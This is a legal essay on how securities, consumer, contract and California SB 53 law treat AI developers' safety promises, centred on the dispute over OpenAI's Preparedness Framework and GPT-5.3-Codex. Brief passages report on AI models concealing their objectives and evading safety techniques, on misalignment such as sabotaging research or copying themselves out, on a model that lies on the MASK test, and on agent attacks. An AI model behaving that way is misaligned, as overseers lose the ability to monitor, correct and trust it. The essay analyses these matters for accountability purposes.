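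| BP | Its new safety management system governed all its projects and sites | The system allegedly did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon, where 11 people died in 2010 | A judge let some of the claims proceed, but investors who bought before the spill could not sue as a class |
| Boeing | After the first 737 MAX crash, the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | An internal review had found that its flight-control software posed a safety issue | Boeing paid $200 million to settle with the SEC in 2022, without admitting wrongdoing |
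| Cigna | It had policies to comply with Medicare's rules, and employees had a responsibility to act with integrity | Regulators found widespread failures and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers | An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019 |

In *Singh v. Cigna*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, called Cigna's statements "a textbook example of puffery" and described the suit as an attempt to present bad management as fraud. Cigna had said it had compliance policies, which was probably true, and that the rules were complicated, but it had not said its employees always followed them.

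These cases differ in whether a record would have proved the statement false on the day the company made it. For Massey, the injury log would have done so, and for BP, a list of the rigs that the system covered. Cigna's investors had no such record, because a company can have a policy and hope that people will comply with it, yet still violate regulations.

A vague statement is riskier when a company uses it to answer a specific worry. A judge might well have dismissed Boeing's phrase as puffery if the company had used it to launch the plane. But Boeing said it weeks after a crash that killed 189 people, when the public wanted to know whether the MAX was safe, and after its own reviewers had decided that the software needed to change. Because Boeing settled, no judge ruled on the SEC's reading, though a federal judge in Chicago let part of a separate shareholder suit proceed. In the Massey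 case, too, the judge let investors challenge broader assurances along with the injury rate.

BP's case shows that investors can identify a false safety statement and still have trouble recovering money. They argued that BP had hidden how likely an accident was, and that the Deepwater Horizon explosion revealed the risk. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let investors who had bought before the spill sue together on that theory. Had they known the true risk, some would have avoided the shares, but others would have bought anyway at a slightly lower price, so the court could not award everyone the full drop in the share price. Investors who bought after the spill had an easier case. BP had told them that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking while some of its internal estimates were much higher, and it paid them $175 million. If an AI company overstated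 its model's safety for years and the model then caused a disaster, its shareholders would face the same difficulty as the investors who bought BP shares before the spill.

For companies in California, the closest precedent for a dispute over a safety framework may be a 2017 decision about Hewlett-Packard's ethics code. The chief executive had promoted the code and then broken it, but the Ninth Circuit held that such codes are "inherently aspirational" and do not imply that everyone obeys them. By that reasoning, a developer that breaks its framework has not necessarily defrauded its shareholders. Investors have a much better claim if the developer announces that it followed the framework, knowing it had not.

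### What AI developers tell investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 and made the document public on October 26. In it, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people "within our organization" shared the concern, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A month before the release, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had included a joke version with a similar warning, which began by saying there was "no guarantee" that the products would not precipitate the collapse of civilization.

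The risk section of Anthropic's offering document runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that work. It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

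These warnings give Anthropic a good defense. An investor who lost money when a model escaped its controls would struggle to claim that the company hadn't disclosed the risk. Engelmayer accepted a far less detailed warning from SolarWinds.

But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook had told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, without saying that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused some of that data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over the omission. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the word "may" in Anthropic's sentence about measuring alignment could matter. If its researchers had already found before the offering that their measurements were becoming less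 reliable, investors could call the sentence a half-truth. Anthropic would answer that it had disclosed the underlying problem, which was that its models were getting better at hiding what they were doing, and a judge might well accept that.

Unlike readers who found the warnings extreme, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right about the costs, the first shareholder to sue might object to too much caution. For example, if Anthropic withheld a profitable model because it was unsafe and the share price fell, investors could argue that the company had understated how much revenue it was prepared to give up. The argument would probably fail, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and says openly that it does not only pursue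 profit, but investors and the public may disagree about which safety statements are misleading.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. He wants a second prospectus for the public, which securities law does not require. A company injured by an escaped AI agent cannot recover under Rule 10b-5 unless it also traded the developer's shares, and if shareholders win, the money goes to them.

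Longer-established companies have described the risks less dramatically. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports that flawed algorithms or biased data could lead to legal liability and damage its reputation. Such a generic warning is unlikely to be false, but it gives investors little to compare with what the company knows.

### Which safety statements investors could use

Anthropic also describes its safety practices in several places outside the registration statement, and the wording often determines whether a description refers to existing practice or to an aim. In its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic explains how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. "Meeting" is a claim about existing practice, like SolarWinds' claim about passwords, while "working towards" would be true of almost any company making an effort. An investor would have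 to read the entries below that sentence to find out which verb applied to each commitment.

Anthropic (2026) calls its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "voluntary". That word helps the company rebut a claim that it had a duty to follow the policy, but not a claim that it falsely said it had followed it, since SolarWinds' Security Statement was voluntary too. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. It has sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. A plan to commission such a review is a statement about the future, but once Anthropic publishes a report and says who reviewed it and what they saw, investors can check those statements against the facts.

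California's SB 53 will probably produce more statements of this kind, because it makes large developers publish information about their tests of new models. Numbers in system cards are the clearest examples. If a listed developer wrote that its model had refused 91.5% of harmful requests, but didn't disclose that it had left out the requests that worked, the case would closely resemble the one over Massey's injury rate. If the developer had reported the test honestly and attackers later found a better jailbreak, investors would have no claim based on that number.

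Even if a published number was false, investors would have to show who knew it was false. At SolarWinds, Brown was responsible for the Security Statement and also received warnings about the company's weaknesses. At a large AI developer, those roles may be split between an executive who approves a blog post without seeing the test behind it and a researcher who knows the test is unreliable but never sees the post. Courts disagree about when they can combine what different employees knew and attribute it to the company. An investor's best evidence would be a message telling the executive about the problem before publication.

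### The suits so far

No investor appears to have sued a frontier AI developer over a safety framework or a system card. In the closest cases, Tesla shareholders have complained that the company's self-driving technology was dangerous and that its capabilities were exaggerated.

On December 2, 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Michigan pension funds over Tesla's marketing of its autonomous driving features, including Elon Musk's safety claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges noted that Tesla had told drivers to stay fully attentive. They concluded that Musk had represented only that "a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it", not that the technology on its own drove more safely than a human.

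The Ninth Circuit judges chose one reading and judged the investors' claims by it. The FTC's rule for ambiguous claims might have led to the opposite result. An AI developer that calls its model "safer" could therefore defeat a shareholder lawsuit over that word but still lose to a consumer-protection agency. The Ninth Circuit's decision is unpublished, so later judges need not follow it.

Another group of Tesla shareholders sued in Texas in August 2025, after the company's first public test of its robotaxis in Austin. The cars sped, drove over a curb and let passengers out in the middle of the road, and Tesla's shares fell 6.1% in two trading days, a loss of about $68 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2025). CFO Dive reports that the suit covers people who bought shares during a period of more than two years before the test and accuses Tesla of hiding a "significant risk". The price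 drop helps the investors show a loss, but the test alone does not prove that an earlier statement was false. The investors would also need evidence that Tesla's executives knew the cars drove this badly when they praised the technology.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, for ignoring warnings. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes one against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The suit accuses the directors of letting Alphabet mislead the public, but it concerns the use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train models rather than the models' safety.

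SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, went public with terms that ban shareholder class actions and send disputes to arbitration or to Texas' Business Court. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect a challenge to the terms, which they think could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Federal law bars state courts from hearing Rule 10b-5 suits, so if the terms survive, a fraud claim over the safety of xAI's chatbot would probably go to an arbitrator. Few shareholders with small losses would pay to bring such a claim individually.

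## One ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Consumer law, contract law and securities law can each give the same safety promise a different meaning. A dispute from February 2026 is a good test case because it concerned a single line of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI conceded that the line's wording was ambiguous.

On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long technical tasks. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, reporting no definitive proof that the model was that capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that capability and treated the model as High.

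OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity. Most of them deal with outsiders who might misuse or steal the model, but one deals with misalignment, which is when a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. Before "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard, which it describes in an appendix.

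The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and argued that it had broken California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had already written in a system card note that "the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

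OpenAI did not claim to have the safeguards. It monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what the sentence meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy.

### The two readings

The Midas Project reads the sentence as requiring OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards when it uses a model with High cyber capability widely inside the company. OpenAI reads it as requiring those safeguards when the model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

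| The model has | If A, then S | If A and B, then S |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| A but not B | Safeguards required | Not required |
| B but not A | Not required by this line | Not required by this line |

The readings differ only for a model that has A but not B (long-range autonomy), and OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model. If the model did have long-range autonomy, OpenAI had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading.

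OpenAI's framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without a human directing it, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust way to test for this. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks for tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the rankings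 for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model did. It also could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but it proceeded as if the model lacked it. The two abilities overlap, because one way to qualify as High is to automate a cyber operation from start to finish, and a model that can do this is at least close to long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out such automation. It could reply that a person might still have to choose the targets or step in along the way, but it would need better tests to show that this kept the model short of long-range autonomy.

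### What the rest of the framework suggests

The disputed line is in a table where each row gives a capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI requires. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the risk column, in a sentence about models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy, but it does contain other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy.

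OpenAI can reply that the columns should be read together. Its heading for the last column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the same row. The only risk in that row that clearly calls for misalignment safeguards is the one that depends on autonomy, and it would be odd to require precautions against a danger the model could not pose.

A separate entry on long-range autonomy also favors the Midas Project's reading. In it, OpenAI says it may require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has this ability and is also rated High in any area OpenAI tracks. If the cybersecurity line applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that entry, though it would still add something because the entry is labeled a "potential response" and calls for a report.

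The more important passage, in the appendix that the disputed line cites, lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to show that a model meets the misalignment standard, with tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. If the duty arose only for autonomous models, no model subject to it could use this option. The appendix makes more sense if High cyber capability triggers the duty and OpenAI can then satisfy it by showing that the model lacks autonomy.

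This brings the two readings closer together than they first appear. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might not have needed any new safeguards if reliable tests had shown that the model could not act alone. In practice, the readings differ when no one knows whether B is present. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to prove that B is absent, while on OpenAI's reading it has no obligation until someone establishes that B is present.

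Some critics deny that the line is ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so he had an interest in seeing the law applied strictly. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also reached this conclusion.

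Better evidence comes from AI Lab Watch's April 2025 review, written long before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewer thought High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, but also noted that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability" and called the framework unclear on the point. That supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity, but is less helpful to its February 2026 statement that it had "recently realized" the problem, since the reviewer had publicly pointed it out ten months earlier.

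### One line under four kinds of law

OpenAI has conceded that the line is ambiguous and says it honestly meant the narrower reading. The legal effect of both points would vary greatly depending on which law applies.

| Law | Effect of the ambiguity | Effect of OpenAI's honest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | Hurts OpenAI if reasonable consumers could take the broader reading | None on liability under the FTC Act |
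| Contract | Hurts OpenAI if other evidence does not settle the meaning | Little, unless OpenAI shared its view with the other party |
| Investor fraud | Helps OpenAI, because it makes knowing falsehood harder to prove | Usually a defense |
| SB 53, duty to follow the framework | Unsettled | The law provides no good-faith exception |
| SB 53, ban on misleading statements | Probably helps OpenAI | A defense if the statement was also reasonable |

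Under the FTC's rule for ambiguous claims, OpenAI's own note would be strong evidence against the company. OpenAI wrote that the line "could give the impression" that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. But the FTC would need to show that reasonable consumers formed that impression and cared about it. Few people choosing a coding tool would have read the line, which is in a technical table and concerns how OpenAI uses a model internally.

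An enforcer might have a stronger case based on the sentence at the start of the system card where OpenAI says it is treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". A reader could reasonably take this to mean all of them. The note about misalignment safeguards comes much later, so it might not correct that impression. But most people who read system cards are specialists, who are more likely than ordinary consumers to find the note. The FTC could probably establish that the sentence is ambiguous and still lose on materiality.

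Suppose a bank's contract with OpenAI included the framework. A judge would start with the plain meaning of the ambiguous sentence and read it together with the rest of the document, including the appendix. Judges also try to avoid readings that make part of a contract redundant. Both approaches favor the bank, though neither is conclusive.

California judges can also consider outside evidence of what the words mean, if the words could reasonably have that meaning. The state supreme court established this in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage* (1968). A 2025 email telling the bank that the safeguards depended on autonomy would help OpenAI greatly. An intention OpenAI never communicated would not help, and the February 2026 note would help little because OpenAI wrote it when it already had a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

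If the meaning remained uncertain, the judge would interpret the sentence against the party that caused the uncertainty, as California's Civil Code directs. OpenAI wrote the framework alone, so the bank would probably win. The bank's advantage would be smaller if its lawyers had helped draft the sentence.

A publicly traded developer could face the same dispute with its shareholders. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a precedent involving Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, which had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". In March 2025, a federal judge in Michigan held that investors could sue over "Level 4", which has a technical definition in an industry standard, but not over "fully driverless", because a reasonable investor would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

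"High" is also a defined term, so an investor could argue that "activating the associated safeguards" promised everything the framework associates with that level. However, OpenAI wrote the definition, and it is unclear which safeguards follow from it, so a judge could not resolve the question by looking up an industry standard.

The investor would have even more trouble proving fraud. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model and disclosed that its monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need. Companies that know they have broken a promise do not usually draw attention to it. The investor would need evidence such as an internal message from before the release in which staff agreed that the safeguards were mandatory.

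**The attorney general under SB 53.** SB 53 is the only one of these laws written for safety frameworks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It separately prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with that framework or how it manages catastrophic risk.

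The second rule has an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception does not cover the duty to comply. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore avoid a penalty for saying that it complied, yet still face one for failing to comply. When OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, it probably had enough support in the framework's text to qualify for the exception, even if a judge later rejected its reading.

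Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation (California, 2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. A judge could borrow the rule from contract law that ambiguous language is read against whoever wrote it, in this case the developer. There is good reason to do so, since a framework would hardly bind a developer that could choose between meanings after releasing a model. OpenAI might object that it needs fair notice before the state can penalize it. Wyndham, a hotel group, had difficulty with that objection when it challenged the FTC's security standards and lost. The objection would be harder for OpenAI to sustain because OpenAI wrote the standard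 in question, whereas Wyndham had not written the FTC's.

But resolving every ambiguity against developers would also encourage them to promise less. Some have already found a way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

### Which framework does SB 53 cover?

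OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's law. The document describes tailoring "appropriate" mitigations to a model's capability and says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It omits the disputed line and does not list misalignment safeguards as a requirement for models with High cyber capability.

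OpenAI published this document almost four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not establish which text applied in February. The Midas Project assumed that the *Preparedness Framework* applied. If Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over the February release, he would have to prove that assumption before a judge interpreted the words "in conjunction with".

For later events, including the July attack on Hugging Face, the duty to comply probably applies to the May document. Bonta could argue that the two frameworks are linked, because OpenAI says they "together describe OpenAI's practices". But OpenAI also says the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond its legal obligations, which suggests it meant to keep those practices voluntary. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid this way, since it applies to any material statement a developer makes about managing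 catastrophic risk, in any document.

### Can a system card change the promise?

OpenAI presented its note as an explanation of what the framework had always meant. A court could treat the note as evidence of that meaning but would not have to accept it, just as a court does not have to accept one party's account of what an old contract meant.

If the note was an amendment, OpenAI has other problems. California's SB 53 lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish the modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI did not publish a new version with the system card, but said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions. Under OpenAI's own procedure, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and management decides on them. OpenAI did not mention either step in the note.

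An amendment might also have come too late to answer the Midas Project's whole complaint. The disputed sentence applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, which can begin well before a public release. In the system card, OpenAI says it had started monitoring "internally deployed models such as GPT-5.3-Codex" five months earlier. If its staff were already using this model widely in January, when SB 53 took effect, a change announced on February 5 could not excuse that earlier use.

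Under SB 53, a developer can use a system card as the transparency report that must accompany a new model. A large developer must summarize in that report the steps it took to fulfill its framework, so it would be strange if the report could also change the framework's requirements. The note still matters for future contracts, because a customer who read it before signing one with OpenAI could hardly claim to have relied on the broader reading.

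OpenAI might also argue that its Safety Advisory Group had the authority to settle the question. The framework gives the group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered. But that clause does not extend to this dispute, which was about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed. Nobody disputed that the model was covered.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made a similar argument. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Like OpenAI, xAI turned "if A" into "if A and B", even though its promise contained an exact number. Its text supported this reading less than OpenAI's did, since OpenAI's extra condition appeared in the next column of the same table.

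### What OpenAI tells the state in confidence

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so the Midas Project cannot check what OpenAI has told the state about GPT-5.3-Codex.

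Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, warn that such records can be compared with a company's public statements. This happened to Cruise after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to report the accident to regulators. The judge compared Cruise's public account with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough to support claims that Cruise's statements were false and that it knew this.

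OpenAI said publicly that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in substitute tests. If OpenAI told the state that the model might well have that ability, both statements could be literally true, because weak tests can miss an ability the model has. The public statement might still mislead. Bonta could use the confidential summary to argue that OpenAI was required to have the safeguards even if it read the framework correctly.

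The Cooley lawyers advise companies to use the same terms in every document, which would help everyone. They also suggest that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. Plain wording may help a company avoid lawsuits, but it would give the public fewer promises that anyone could check.

### No ruling

Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have ruled on the Midas Project's allegation. Bonta's failure to sue does not mean he accepted OpenAI's reading. He may have doubted that the *Preparedness Framework* was the right document, or decided that a penalty of at most $1 million per violation was not worth the effort.

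In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard after the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring all agentic uses of its Astra model for misalignment, including during training and testing, and that the monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. This goes well beyond the after-the-fact monitoring it had described in February. It may satisfy the Midas Project's reading of the sentence for Astra, but OpenAI could have adopted it simply because Astra was more dangerous.

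Other developers therefore still do not know whether a court would read an ambiguous framework against them, or whether they must prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability before relying on its absence. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, so Bonta's time to sue under SB 53 over the February release could run out in February 2027. He would have four years to sue over the violation under the Unfair Competition Law.

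## How fast courts decide and how well they understand the technology

No court had ruled on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026, less than a year after OpenAI released it. That is not a long wait compared with earlier cases. The table gives dates for several of them.

| Dispute | Promise or incident | Filing | First ruling on the words | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Passport | Privacy group's complaint to the FTC, July 2001 | August 2002 | None | Settled on filing |
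| Nike's factories | Statements in the late 1990s | 1998 | None | Settled, September 2003 |
| Wyndham | Break-ins, 2008 and 2009 | June 2012 | April 2014 | Settled, December 2015 |
| SolarWinds | Attack disclosed, December 2020 | October 2023 | July 2024 | Dropped, November 2025 |
| Tesla's self-driving claims | Statements from 2019 on | February 2023 | September 2024 | Dismissal upheld, December 2025 |
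| Musk v. OpenAI | OpenAI founded, December 2015 | February 2024 | None | Musk lost for suing too late, May 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Shooting at Florida State University, April 2025 | June 2026 | None yet | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | November 2026 | None yet | Pending |

Only three of these disputes produced a ruling on the wording of the promises. The rulings came 22 months after filing in Wyndham, nine in SolarWinds and 19 in Tesla. All three were on motions to dismiss, so the judges had heard no evidence. In Wyndham, the judge decided only that customers could plausibly have read the privacy policy as covering the chain's franchised hotels.

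OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and less than seven months later, by September 1, it was applying the same framework to GPT-6 Astra. Even the SolarWinds ruling took longer than that. If someone had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex the day it was released and the judge had taken 19 months to rule, the decision would have come in September 2027. Developers revise their frameworks often, so the framework's wording might have changed by then.

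A late ruling is still useful if companies keep making the same promise. AI developers will probably go on promising "monitoring" for as long as they build models, so a California judge's decision in 2028 about what "robust monitoring" meant in 2026 would matter to them. A ruling on OpenAI's old promise not to release models above "medium" risk would be much less useful because OpenAI dropped that promise in April 2025, though the ruling could still decide who owes money for past conduct.

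The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex falls in between. OpenAI has said it will clarify the disputed line, after which few people will care what the old wording meant. But a judge would also have to decide whether a developer that cannot measure a dangerous ability may assume that the model lacks it. That question will come up again with other models and other companies' frameworks.

### Where the time goes

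Florida's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*), and sued less than eight weeks later. The two sides then spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. Florida called OpenAI's arguments for federal court "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused it of trying to delay the litigation (Mealey's, 2026, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*). The state won that dispute in September, more than three months after filing, but no judge had yet considered any safety statements.

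A party that can't wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues. Judges can decide these requests quickly. Elon Musk's xAI sued California at the end of December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and a judge refused to block the law in early March. But in a preliminary ruling, the judge is predicting who will win, usually from limited evidence.

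A ruling can also come too late. On September 28, Florida asked the judge in its case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI ended the pause on October 1, and six weeks later Florida's request was still pending.

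The October suits may improve the odds of an early ruling. Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims in parallel, and that Iowa has added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. One of those courts may well rule sooner than Florida's, but the others wouldn't have to follow its decision.

### Why most suits come after the harm

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. Nothing had gone wrong yet, but he argued in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the products could irreparably harm Hawaii and the rest of the country.

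In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* because Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. A plaintiff must have suffered an injury or face an imminent one, the defendant must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to fix it. A threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The judge italicized the verbs in Hunt's complaint, which said that jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misappropriate Hawaiian culture. She also found that he faced no danger that other residents didn't share, and that his expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake.

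The judge also reasoned that banning OpenAI from Hawaii would not remove the danger, because other companies could still offer comparable systems there. By that logic, suing any one AI company over a risk becomes harder as more companies pose the same risk. She gave Hunt leave to amend most of his claims, and that October OpenAI argued again that potential future harms were not an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

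A person exposed to a risk may still lack standing to claim damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. People whose data an escaped AI agent could have reached, but didn't, would probably lack standing too.

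Federal courts also require a dispute to be ripe, meaning that it does not depend on events that may never happen. If someone sued today claiming that OpenAI would break its promise to "halt further development" of some future Critical model, a judge would almost certainly call the suit premature, because OpenAI might never build the model, or might build it and keep the promise. Under a narrow exception in contract law, one party can sue before a breach if the other clearly announces that it will not perform.

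A consumer deception claim can avoid much of this. A business that paid for a model because of a false assurance lost money when it paid, even if the model never does any damage. *Kwikset*, the case about falsely labeled locks, rests on the same idea. The business still has to show that the assurance influenced its purchase, and it can recover only for what it bought, a loss that has little to do with the danger to everyone else.

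Public enforcers can act earlier. The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law. California's Unfair Competition Law covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and Florida's statute covers anyone "likely to violate" it. State courts don't have to apply the federal rules on standing, and a state enforcing its own consumer law generally doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. California's Supreme Court has made preliminary injunctions easier for government plaintiffs to get. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a statute provides for an injunction and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

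Even so, Florida sued after a shooting and California after a cyberattack. The law didn't force either state to wait, and the FTC brought its Passport case against Microsoft without alleging any breach. More likely, attorneys general learn about a problem the way everyone else does, and they can more easily justify spending money on a case once there are victims.

### Suing to prevent a catastrophe

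In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii's federal court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. An important difference in the AI cases is that the heads of AI companies say their own technology could be catastrophic, while the physicists running the collider said it was safe.

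The four advocacy groups that sued five developers in November, whose lawyers include former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, are relying on those admissions. Claims Journal quotes them as writing that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. By suing five companies in state court, the groups avoid the federal standing rules and lessen Hunt's problem with competitors, but they still have to show that they lost money or property.

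In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) describes the injunction the groups want. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of November 12, 2026, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. He finds the groups' evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is "considerably more difficult". He objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, although people use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly.

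Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* answered the title's question with "not so fast". *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay by a non-lawyer who had asked around, reports similar pessimism. It suggests that American courts are better at stopping people from repeating a dangerous act than at predicting new deadly ones, so the outcome depends on what counts as the same act. A judge who knows that a reckless car chase endangers its passengers would surely conclude the same about a van chase. It is much less clear that a judge would treat an AI agent breaking into a website as an earlier instance of one disabling a power grid.

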